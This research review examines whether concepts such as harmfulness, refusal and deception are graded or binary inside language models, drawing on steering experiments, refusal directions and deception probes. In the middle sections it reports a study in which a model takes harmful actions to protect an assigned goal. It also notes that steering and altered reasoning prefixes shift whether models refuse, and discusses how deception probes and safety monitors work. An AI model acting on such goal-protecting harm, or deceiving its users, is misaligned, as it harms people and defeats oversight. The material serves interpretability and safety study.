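Activity can also look graded or binary depending on whether researchers look at one neuron or many. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, a modelling study, notes that the activity of a population can rise gradually even when its individual neurons jump between levels. Similarly, several features in a language model could switch on at different strengths while the score along a direction rises smoothly.

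Better recordings have helped. Researchers could rarely record many LIP neurons with the same preferred location at once, because these neurons aren't grouped together (*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*). *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* used denser probes to record 54 to 203 LIP neurons per session, along with neurons in the superior colliculus, which receives signals from LIP. Activity in the two areas looked similar when averaged over trials, but single trials showed different processes. Evidence accumulation remains the common model of such decisions, according to *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026).

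Language models are much easier to study in this respect because a researcher can run the same prompt a thousand times and record every activation without measurement noise.

### Three dose-response patterns

The theory predicts that a concept's probability keeps rising with steering strength, but useful behaviour often doesn't. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model along directions for five traits, including autonomy and eagerness to use tools. The model worked on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Without steering, it mostly asked the user for help. The table counts all tool calls except these requests as independent.

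| Strength | Autonomy: independent calls per task | Autonomy: tasks with no calls of any kind | Tool use: independent calls per task | Tool use: tasks with no calls of any kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | – | – |

Yap describes three patterns:

- **Inverted U.** Steering for autonomy increased independent action up to a point, and then the model stopped using tools altogether. Steering for deference followed a similar course, with a narrower useful range.
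- **Phase transition.** At strengths 1 and 2, the tool-use direction left more tasks without any tool call. At 3, this share fell sharply, and 88% of the model's calls were web searches.
- **Pure suppression.** The directions for persistence and risk calibration mainly made the model stop asking the user, without leading it to do much else.

With so few strengths tested, the shapes of the curves are uncertain. For autonomy, there are no measurements between the useful effect at 3 and the complete collapse at 5, so the decline could be gradual or sudden.

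Whether the results show a phase transition also depends on the measure, because the average number of independent calls rises at every step. Even that average is misleading, because a few tasks account for much of the increase. Yap reports an effect size of 0.39 at strength 3, which is the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. A difference of 3.7 calls then implies a standard deviation of about 13 calls among the steered tasks. With an average of only 4, a spread that wide means a few tasks must have dozens of calls each.

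A yes-or-no measure can hide the collapse completely. One of Yap's measures counts a task as autonomous if the model never asks the user. At strength 5 it made no calls at all, so by this measure it was autonomous in all 50 tasks. (Yap's main results use counts of calls, which avoid this problem.)

Other studies have found similar limits. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies three points along the strength scale: where the behaviour flips, where steering works best and where the output collapses. At steering strengths of 0.03 and above, Qwen2.5 models also began to produce Chinese words that matched the target emotion.

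### When a wide gap doesn't help

A direction that separates two classes well does not always steer well, even though we might expect it to if steering adds an amount of a concept. In Yap's results, probes for risk calibration and tool use, trained at the same layer, fitted their labels almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), and their directions were about equally long. Steering along the tool-use direction led the model to use more tools, while steering along the risk-calibration direction only suppressed behaviour. However, the tool-use effect was modest and depended on those few unusual tasks.

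*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from pirate talk to deception, and found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the gap separating the two classes and the average trait score under steering. The paper describes the gap inconsistently, in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. The outcome measure was also the steered score rather than the change from the unsteered score, so a behaviour that the model already showed could score well even if steering had no effect.

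Braun reached the opposite conclusion using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative activations were better separated along the steering direction. The studies measured separation differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Braun's measures included a discriminability index, which accounts for the spread within each class, whereas Bas and Novak used the raw difference. Bas and Novak also found that larger training sets gave smaller raw differences and better steering.

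Separation may also matter less than whether later parts of the model use the direction. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's final step, which turns activations into next-word scores, to activations from earlier layers and measured how often this gave the correct word. Across 24 pairs of answer classes, the highest rate at any layer was a good predictor of steering's effect in five models, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering could change which continent a model named but had almost no effect on whether a number was odd or even.

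At a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover more than 70% of the correct answers in every group of questions, while the model's own final step recovered none. Steering at that layer did nothing, so an auditor who steers along a direction and sees no effect can't conclude that the model lacks the concept. These tests used single-word answers, and an open-ended behaviour such as deception may work differently.

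### One class gap, two measures

On Bajwa and Poesio's scale, a strength of +1 equals the full difference between the two class averages. If a shift of that size were enough to turn one class into the other, steering should make the model respond to an honest transcript as it would to a deceptive one.

They measured the effect of steering in two ways. For the readout, they steered the activations for a transcript, asked the model whether the assistant in it had been deceptive, and compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". They scaled the result so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant the full difference between honest and deceptive transcripts. For generated behaviour, they steered the model as it wrote a reply, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly the reply showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10. They did the same for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and for awareness of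 high stakes.

The measures often disagreed. The table gives results for the difference between averages, on test sets unlike the training data.

| Behaviour | Strength | Readout | Judge's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception in role-play | +2 | 0.35 | Within 1.3 points of the unsteered 6.7 |
| High stakes in real conversations | +2 | 1.34 | 2.4, up from 1.7 |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | +1 | −0.92 | 9.4, up from about 1 |

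For high stakes, the readout behaved much like an amount, with values of 0.23, 0.72 and 1.34 at steering strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, but the model's replies barely changed. For deception in role-play, the readout was only 0.13 at +1, and it rose by 0.12 at −2, although an amount should have fallen. For sycophancy, the model agreed with users' false sums almost every time at +1, yet it became less likely to call a steered transcript sycophantic.

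Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the readout measures how the model perceives a transcript, while the judge measures the behaviour steering produces. On this view, steering along the high-stakes direction changed the model's assessment of a situation but not its replies.

The sycophancy rating was flat at +0.5 and above 9 at +1, but this jump may not reflect an abrupt switch. The rating at each strength comes from 24 replies generated with greedy decoding, which would make gradual changes in probability look abrupt on each prompt. The replies also became much less coherent, falling from 9.2 out of 10 at +0.5 to 4.2 at +1, and were gibberish at +2.

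A strength of +1 may also have moved activations by more than one class gap. The researchers added a direction at each of five consecutive layers, and each addition carries over to later layers. If the five directions were similar, the additions could have added up to several gaps by the last of these layers, moving the activation far beyond the average example of the behaviour.

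## Harmfulness and refusal

In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, steering along the high-stakes direction changed how the model assessed a transcript but barely changed its replies. Harmfulness may likewise be an assessment, and refusal a decision. The bracket circuit described earlier suggests how this could work. One part of the model would compute how harmful a request is, and a later part would trigger a refusal if the harmfulness exceeded a cut-off.

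If this is right, the model should represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Its harm score should rise with the amount of harm, even among requests it refuses. Refusal should depend on the harm score but switch on abruptly rather than increase gradually.

### Two tokens, two directions

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this direction also represents harmfulness, as many researchers had assumed. They examined the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. They chose these tokens because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the formatting was missing, which suggested that refusal often forms at the formatting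 tokens.

At each token, the researchers located two clusters of activations, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for instructions that the model handled wrongly.

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
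| Harmful but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

At the first token, activations cluster by harmfulness, and at the second, they cluster by what the model is about to do. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, so the two are nearly at right angles.

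Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues used another test to tell the directions apart. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of the request, and that steering along the refusal direction mostly doesn't. We would expect this if refusal came after an assessment of harm, and it also fits their finding about jailbreaks, mentioned earlier. *HARC* (2026) likewise describes the two directions as separable.

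The answer "No" complicates this test because it means the request is harmless, but the word also often appears in refusals. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* raised this problem, pointing out that a model that answers "No" hasn't declined to answer. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely, and that it would be interesting to know whether models represent declining itself. If that is all the direction does, a refusal score could be graded even when every reply is either a full refusal or a full answer.

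The clusters are good evidence that there are two concepts, but they can't show whether either one is graded, because even a moderately harmful request has to be closer to one cluster or the other. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. A single harm score may therefore be a poor way to compare different kinds of harm, such as fraud and assault.

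### Harm scores at three levels of explicitness

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured both scores in Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. The study used 647 harmful requests, each phrased indirectly, directly and bluntly. Two language models checked that the versions of each request asked for the same thing. Two people who checked a sample of 100 agreed in 97% and 100% of cases.

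Karne sampled eight replies to each version of a request and counted that version as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct versions and 12 of the blunt versions. Karne then measured harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the end of the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues had. Scores are given in standard deviations, calculated from the scores for 10,000 ordinary prompts.

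| Wording | Outcome | Requests | Average harm score | Average refusal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect | Answered | 340 | 1.22 | 2.51 |
| Indirect | Refused | 307 | 3.06 | 6.27 |
| Direct | Answered | 71 | 1.54 | 3.09 |
| Direct | Refused | 576 | 3.86 | 7.49 |
| Blunt | Answered | 12 | 1.52 | 2.89 |
| Blunt | Refused | 635 | 4.90 | 8.26 |

The thresholds that flag 1% of the ordinary prompts are 2.11 for harm and 3.44 for refusal, both between the averages for answered and refused requests. The scores of individual answered and refused requests overlap much more than the averages suggest. Among the indirect versions, 66% of refused requests and 24% of answered ones scored above the harm threshold, while 94% and 27% scored above the refusal threshold.

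The average harm score of refused requests rises from 3.06 for indirect wording to 4.90 for blunt wording. This is hard to explain with a two-state code, because if all refused requests were in the same "harmful" state, their average score should be about the same for every wording. A change in which requests the model refuses probably doesn't explain the rise either. The refused blunt requests include hundreds that the model answered when they were worded indirectly. Their harm scores were low then, so adding them should pull the average down. The harm score therefore seems to have more than two levels, but it isn't clear what the levels measure.

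### Harm or blunt wording?

The three versions of each request ask for the same thing, so a perfect measure of harm would give them the same score. But the average harm score across all 647 requests, both answered and refused, is 2.1 for the indirect versions, 3.6 for the direct and 4.8 for the blunt. The rise of 2.7 from indirect to blunt is larger than the gap of 1.8 between answered and refused requests in the indirect versions. Karne concludes that the model treats explicit wording as a sign of harm.

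A lower score for an indirect request than for a blunt one may be appropriate if the score reflects the model's confidence that a request is harmful, rather than the degree of harm. A blunt request leaves little doubt about what the user wants, whereas an indirect one could come from someone with a harmless purpose, even if the harm it could lead to is just as serious.

Karne considered a related objection, that the indirect requests are milder, and tested it by having two automated graders compare the model's answers with the original request. The model refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in an indirect form. For 297 of these, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. This shows that answering was still dangerous, but not that the model should have been equally confident about the user's purpose each time.

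Another experiment suggests that blunt wording can lead a classifier to label a request unsafe even when the request is no more harmful. Karne used Qwen3Guard, a separate model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, and calculated the average change in its activations from the indirect version of a request to the blunt one. He then added half of this change to its activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe rose from 26% to 91%. A change of the same size calculated from indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests raised the share to 70%, while a random change had almost no effect. Karne tested this on only one classifier and doesn't consider it proof.

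Because the study holds the harm fixed, it can't show whether the score also rises with the amount of harm. To find out, a researcher could ask about thefts of $10, $1,000 and $100,000 in equally direct language, then repeat the three requests in blunter language. The score should rise with the sum at each level of bluntness if it measures severity, but only with bluntness if it measures wording.

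### Why sorted averages look like two states

Sorting requests by outcome can create wide gaps between the groups' average scores even when the score is continuous, so the gaps in Karne's table do not by themselves show that there are two states. Suppose the refusal scores of all requests form a single bell curve, and the model refuses every request above the centre. The average scores of the refused and answered requests would be 1.6 standard deviations apart, although the scores themselves have no gap. Each group's standard deviation would be 0.6 times that of the whole curve, so the averages would be about 2.6 of the groups' own standard deviations apart.

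Karne's confidence intervals allow an estimate of the same quantity for the real data. In the indirect versions, the harm scores of answered and refused requests have standard deviations of about 1.4 and 1.9, which puts their averages about 1.1 standard deviations apart. For the refusal scores, the gap is about 2.5 standard deviations. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the combined harm scores would have one peak, and the combined refusal scores would have two with a shallow dip between them.

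The refusal gap of 2.5 would fit a graded assessment followed by a binary decision, but it is no larger than the 2.6 that comes from cutting a single bell curve in half. The refusal score might be as continuous as the harm score and more closely related to the outcome. A histogram of the refusal scores would help settle this, but Karne reports only averages and the shares above thresholds.

The two outcomes also hide how often the model complied with each request, since a request counts as answered whether the model complied once in eight attempts or every time. Plotting the refusal score against the number of replies that complied, from zero to eight, would show whether the score changes gradually with the model's tendency to refuse or jumps at some point.

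Comparing the same request in two wordings gives somewhat better evidence. The model refused the blunt and direct versions of 284 requests but answered the indirect version. Between the direct and indirect versions of these requests, the average harm score fell by 2.4 and the average refusal score by 5.0. The averages in the table imply that the scores for the other 363 requests fell by only about 0.9 and 1.0. The harm score fell more where the outcome changed, as it should if refusal depends on it. The difference is even larger for the refusal score, which could mean that this score is closer to binary. However, this comparison also groups requests by outcome, and a bigger change in wording could have lowered both scores without one depending on the other.

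### A severity scale from a model's choices

To test whether a model distinguishes degrees of harm, researchers have to vary the harm. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) used 18 harms, ranging from short delays to 100 deaths. They showed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct every pair, asked which action was more severe, and measured the probability it gave each answer.

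They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which chess organisations use in a similar form to rate players. It gives each harm a number, v, so that

probability of judging harm i worse than harm j = σ(vᵢ − vⱼ),

where σ is the sigmoid. If two harms have the same number, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. With only one number per harm, the fitted scale predicted which action the model would call more severe in 98% of pairs.

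A model that only distinguished minor harms from severe ones would do much worse. Suppose it put nine harms in each group. Of the 153 pairs, 81 would contain one minor and one severe harm, and the model could order these correctly. It would have to guess on the other 72. A single scale would match about 76% of its answers, or somewhat more because the scale is fitted to the guesses too. So Qwen's answers must reflect many levels of severity.

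Jaipersaud and Creager used only the probabilities of Qwen's answers, so their result doesn't show that its activations contain a severity score. Qwen might compare the severity of two descriptions when asked, but not represent severity at other times. However, their severity scale also predicted Qwen's choices in a different task, which makes this less likely.

In that task, Qwen had an assigned goal that it could protect only by doing something harmful. The researchers combined the 18 harms with 14 goals, which they had scaled by importance in the same way, to get 252 conflicts. They predicted the log-odds of choosing the harmful action with a simple formula:

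log-odds = a + b × importance of the goal − c × severity of the harm.

The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that weren't used to fit it. Severity alone explained 30% and importance alone 23%. Adding the category of each harm raised the total only to 59%, so Qwen wasn't just reacting to the type of harm. Estimating a separate effect for each goal and each harm from the conflicts themselves instead raised the share to 81%, so something other than judged severity also makes Qwen more willing to do some harmful things than others.

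The log-odds varied continuously, but most choices were close to all-or-nothing. In a version where Qwen chose and then acted, it almost never took the harmful action in 62 of the 252 conflicts and almost always took it in 135. This is the same flattening seen earlier at the ends of the S-shaped steering curve. A graded quantity can therefore produce nearly binary behaviour without any binary encoding.

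The same amount can also lead to different choices in different settings. When the researchers placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios, the log-odds of choosing harm fell by roughly 7.5, and the conflicts stayed in a similar order. By their fitted line, the chance of the harmful choice in a conflict that started with log-odds of 5 would fall from 99% to 12%. This looks more like a stricter cut-off than a new assessment of each harm.

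In a simulated mailbox, where Qwen had to find the relevant facts itself, it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs. In 84% of runs it neither took the harmful action nor refused, so the low rate of harmful action does not mean that it usually refused.

### Which information refusal depends on

If refusal is a decision about harm, it should depend more on the model's representation of harm than on its other representations of morality. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

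He used 42 pairs of closely matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgments. He ran one request from each pair, replaced all or part of its activation with the other request's, and measured how far this moved the refusal score and a similar score for moral judgment. He first replaced the full activation, then only its components along directions that carry moral content, starting with one direction and adding more. This showed how much of the full replacement's effect each partial replacement reproduced.

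| Moral directions replaced | Share of the effect on moral judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgment kept changing as Reblitz-Richardson replaced more directions, but refusal levelled off after three. Replacing the harm direction alone had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, about as much as replacing any of the larger sets. The effects on refusal are close to the effects on judgment capped at 0.25. He concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on harm and only a little on its other moral information.

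The table's rows differ in how many directions he replaced, while the amount of harm in the requests stays the same. The ceiling therefore means that more kinds of moral information add little to refusal. It doesn't show whether refusal stops rising once a request is harmful enough.

The difference between the two columns is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for a related measure of it (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 directions.

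Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of that on moral judgment, while the harm direction reproduced only 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on moral content broader than harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal depended on more than the harm direction, but the sample of 19 pairs was too small to show how much more.

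Reblitz-Richardson also came closer to testing degree by giving OLMo requests at four levels of severity. The model refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of the requests at those levels, respectively. These refusals are too few to show whether refusal rises gradually with severity or switches on at some level.

His experiments on Llama suggest that refusal is settled partway through the network. Removing harmful content from the activations lowered the refusal score at earlier layers but had no clear effect at layer 16, where adding harmful content still raised the score. If the score at layer 16 simply followed the current amount of harmful content, removing that content should have lowered it there too.

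In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it replies, the choice between refusing and complying seems to become fixed later. Changing the start of the reasoning made the model refuse all seven harmless requests that it would otherwise have answered. The opposite change made it comply with six of ten requests it would otherwise have refused. These samples are small, but they suggest that the choice may not be fixed by the end of the prompt in such a model.

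### One prompt, two outcomes

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied refusal in four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. They sampled five reasoning texts for each of 2,446 prompts, then five replies for each reasoning text. A judge model scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

For one request, the replies that followed the five reasoning texts had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Replies that followed the same reasoning text all had the same score, so the model's 60% refusal rate for this request comes entirely from differences between the reasoning texts.

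The same thing happened to a lesser extent across all the prompts. In a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the scores for a prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.212, which fell to 0.108 among replies that shared a reasoning text. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the reasoning text almost completely determined whether the model refused.

A refusal score could therefore be graded at one point and binary at another. At the end of a prompt like the one above, the model hasn't yet written the reasoning that will decide whether it refuses, so the activations there can represent how likely a refusal is but not whether it will happen. After the reasoning, the scores could fall into two clear groups.

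Models also differed in how early their reasoning settled the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning text. They cut each text off after one sentence, two sentences and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times. In the DeepSeek-trained Llama, the first sentence often settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcomes became more consistent gradually, both in individual reasoning texts and on average.

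Part of the all-or-nothing pattern comes from the scoring. The judge first decides, yes or no, whether the reply is a refusal, and every refusal gets 0. Any other reply gets the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it is. A reply that provides some help with many caveats can therefore get 0.5.

### Mixed cases and the refusal direction

To find a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, Yamaguchi and colleagues needed a group of refused prompts and a group of answered ones. They counted a prompt as refused if at least 80% of its replies scored below 0.2 and as answered if at least 80% scored above 0.8, and they discarded the rest. The table applies this rule to four invented prompts with 25 replies each.

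| Replies | Group |
| --- | --- |
| 24 refusals and 1 full answer | Refused |
| 22 full answers and 3 refusals | Answered |
| 15 refusals and 10 full answers | Discarded |
| 25 partial answers that each score 0.5 | Discarded |

The rule is a sensible way to get a clear contrast, and the researchers used it only for that. But it removes the cases that would show whether refusal has degrees. As with the trimmed harmfulness dataset described earlier, scores for the remaining prompts would probably form two groups even if the model's representation of refusal were graded.

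The last two rows also show that "mixed" can mean different things. In the third row, each reply is clearly a refusal or an answer, but which one the model will give is unpredictable. In the fourth, the model always gives a reply that falls between the two.

The discarded prompts would make a good test set for a direction found from the clear cases. If the end-of-prompt score represents a tendency to refuse, a prompt that the model refuses 15 times out of 25 should score between the clear refusals and the clear compliances, and one that it refuses 18 times should score a little higher. A second direction, which the researchers found using the reasoning texts, could show whether the scores split into two groups once the model has written its reasoning. The prompts that always lead to partial answers would show whether a partial answer lies between refusal and compliance or somewhere else in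 the activation space.

### More than one refusal direction

Describing refusal as a single direction is probably too simple. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe it with "concept cones". A cone contains every direction made by adding positive amounts of a few basic ones, so a model could have many refusal directions. Pan and colleagues (2025) also studied several safety directions, and Joad and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that steering along such directions can have similar effects on behaviour even when the directions differ.

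The number of directions a model uses to represent refusal doesn't determine whether refusal is graded or binary. A model could represent refusal as an amount along one direction, or along several directions that are each on or off.

The number of refusal directions affects how to interpret a refusal score. If a model had several on-or-off refusal signals, one for each type of reason to refuse, a single score could add them up and look graded. Three signals of equal strength, for example, would produce four levels. To rule this out, a researcher would have to plot the score along each direction separately.

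### Training a model to give partial answers

Whether refusal is binary also depends on how developers train the model. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that post-training largely creates the refusal direction. The closest direction he found before post-training had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final one. Training with different rewards could therefore produce a different kind of refusal.

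OpenAI made such a change with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training treated each prompt as either safe or unsafe, and taught the model to answer safe prompts fully and refuse unsafe ones. This worked badly for dual-use questions, where a general answer is harmless but a detailed one could help someone cause harm. OpenAI's o3, for instance, fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused a slightly different version that asked for the same information.

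The new method, called safe-completion, rewards the reply rather than the decision to refuse. One grader scores how well the reply follows the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for no violation. Another scores how helpful the reply is, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores. The table uses invented scores to show how this could work for a dual-use question.

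| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full, dangerous detail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| General answer with one detail too many | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| General answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Safe-completion training can reward a partial answer more than either a full answer or a bare refusal. In a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe-completion training and the other with refusal training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on other prompts. Its safe replies were also more helpful, especially to users with harmful aims, because it explained risks and suggested alternatives instead of just declining.

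Yuan and colleagues also measured how harmful the remaining unsafe replies were, which a simple count would not show. A grader rated each reply on a four-level scale, from negligible to high, based on the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. OpenAI used this scale only for evaluation, not as the training reward. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were in the top two levels, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

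The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may explain only part of the improvement. Failures were also less severe in the controlled comparison on general safety prompts, so the training probably helped.

A graded reward doesn't necessarily produce a graded internal representation. Before the reward stage, OpenAI trained the model to choose between three types of response: a direct answer, a safe-completion, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. The model might represent these as three separate states and vary only the wording within each. It might instead represent how much detail is safe to give, which would be closer to a graded representation.

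A probe trained only on full answers and flat refusals couldn't show whether a model represents safe-completions as a separate category or as points on a scale between the two. In either case, the probe might give a safe-completion a middling score, or score it as an ordinary answer because it contains no apology. Researchers would need to include partial answers with different amounts of detail and check whether their activations form a separate group or spread out between those for full answers and refusals. Yuan and colleagues studied only the models' replies, so their results don't show which kind of representation GPT-5 learned.

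## Deception

A safe-completion is partly a refusal because it answers some of a question and openly declines the rest. A report can be partly deceptive in more ways. It might contain one false claim among ten true ones, only true claims that leave out what the user needed to know, or a claim that the model considers probably false. Whether deception comes in degrees depends on which of its components come in degrees.

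### What people call a lie

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested whether English speakers treat "lie" as a yes-or-no category. They started from three elements of a typical lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these elements, and asked people to rate each story on a scale from 1 (not a lie) to 7 (a lie).

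The Japanese blog post *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (hellog, 2016) quotes the conclusion of a study in which people scored how well the word "lie" fit different stories. The stories varied in three elements: whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. According to that conclusion, the story with all three elements scored by far the highest and the story with none scored by far the lowest. In all 19 pairs where one story had every element of the other and at least one more, most people gave the story with more elements the higher score. The speaker's belief mattered most, followed by the intent to deceive and then actual falsity.

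Coleman and Kay took their results as evidence that lying is a matter of degree. But each of the three elements in their stories was either present or absent, so giving those elements different weights was enough to produce a graded scale. A deception score inside a model could likewise have intermediate values because it adds up a few on-or-off signals.

Their averages also hide disagreement. In one story, a girl who hasn't studied for a test tells her mother that she is sick, and then turns out to have the measles. Of the 68 people, 50 rated her statement as a lie, 14 rated it as not a lie, and only 4 chose the midpoint. The average rating was 5.2, which might suggest that people saw the statement as mostly a lie.

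Labels for such cases also depend on how the question is asked. Turri and Turri, in *Lying, Fast and Slow*, had people think for at least 30 seconds about a statement that the speaker believed was false. Of these people, 94% called it a lie if it was false, but only 58% did if it was true. In an earlier study by the same researchers, nearly 80% called a true statement of this kind a lie when the only answers were "yes" and "no", but only 10% did when the answers separated trying to lie from actually lying. Critics replied that this second pair of answers is unnatural and may lead people to judge the statement's truth instead. A probe trained on yes-or-no labels would therefore learn a cut-off that depends partly on the wording of the question.

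### Lying about something you only doubt

The usual philosophical definitions of lying require the speaker to believe that the statement is false. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, argues that this requirement leaves out two kinds of intermediate case.

In one kind of case, the truth of a statement has degrees. Mickey wants Daisy to date Donald, so he tells her that Donald isn't bald, although he thinks Donald is nearly bald. If "Donald is not bald" is true to degree 0.3, Mickey doesn't believe that it is completely false, but he still seems to be lying. In the other kind, the speaker's belief has degrees. Silvio says that Ruby is Mubarak's niece, which is either true or false, but he thinks there is only a 30% chance that it is true. He seems to be lying too. In terms of the earlier distinction, Mickey's case involves a degree and Silvio's a probability.

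It is hard to say where lying should begin on either scale. If a statement counts as a lie when the speaker gives it a truth value of 0.5, it seems arbitrary to exclude 0.51, and repeating that step would make every statement a lie. Marsili also doubts that people can notice such small differences in their own beliefs. He proposes that a liar must believe the statement is more likely false than true. Under this definition, belief comes in degrees, but a statement still either counts as a lie or does not.

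Marsili's proposal also allows for a third state, in which the speaker has no belief about whether the statement is true. An example is a politician who praises a cause without knowing what its name stands for. He counts this as "bullshit" rather than a lie, so a middling score here shouldn't automatically count as half a lie.

Krauss (2017) proposed a different test, roughly that a liar expects the hearer's beliefs to become less accurate. Marsili replies in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* that this test fits neither the ordinary use of the word "lie" nor people's intuitions about what makes lying wrong. Both accept that some graded quantity matters but disagree about which one.

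A speaker can also misstate how sure they are. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* examines how wording can weaken or strengthen a claim. If a model is 60% sure that an upload worked and writes "The file has definitely uploaded", the file probably did upload, but the model has overstated its certainty.

### Four components

Deception doesn't require a lie. Marsili retells a story about Saint Athanasius, whose pursuers met him on the Nile without recognising him and asked whether Athanasius was close by. He replied, "He is not far from here," and they hurried on. He said something true to mislead them, and it did. So the effect on the hearer should be added to Coleman and Kay's three elements.

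| Component | A yes-or-no case | A graded case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsity | "I deleted the file," when the file is still there | "The folder is tidy now," when most of it is |
| Belief that it is false | The model has just read a clear error message | An ambiguous message makes failure 70% likely |
| Intent to mislead | The model prefers the false report only if the user can't check it | Its preference grows as the benefit of misleading the user grows |
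| Effect on the hearer | The user now believes something false | The user's confidence in something false rises from 50% to 80% |

Whether a statement is false and how it affects the hearer are facts outside the model, so its activations can contain only an estimate of them. Belief and intent would have to be inside the model, and intent is harder to establish. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit doing so. A quarter of its statements describe a secret insider trade, although nothing in the program is aimed at misleading anyone.

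Shkolnikov suggests ruling out such cases by comparing two false reports. A trader who denies a real insider trade keeps the profit, while one who confesses to a trade that never happened gains nothing. If a model favours only the profitable falsehood, the benefit of misleading probably affects its choice. He also looks at the probability the model gives each report rather than at the report it produces, because random sampling can select a false report to which the model gave a low probability. These probabilities are graded, even though a report either admits the trade or doesn't.

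### Pretending to be honest or deceptive

Many deception probes use a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, which closely resembles Bajwa and Poesio's. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the method instructs a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gives it the same unfinished factual statement in both cases. A logistic probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement.

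This recipe keeps the probe from simply learning which facts are true. But the model doesn't deceive anyone in the training examples, and every reply is the start of a plain factual statement. None evades a question, selects convenient truths or exaggerates. The training data also includes no instruction to be slightly deceptive, so it can't show whether the model represents degrees of deception.

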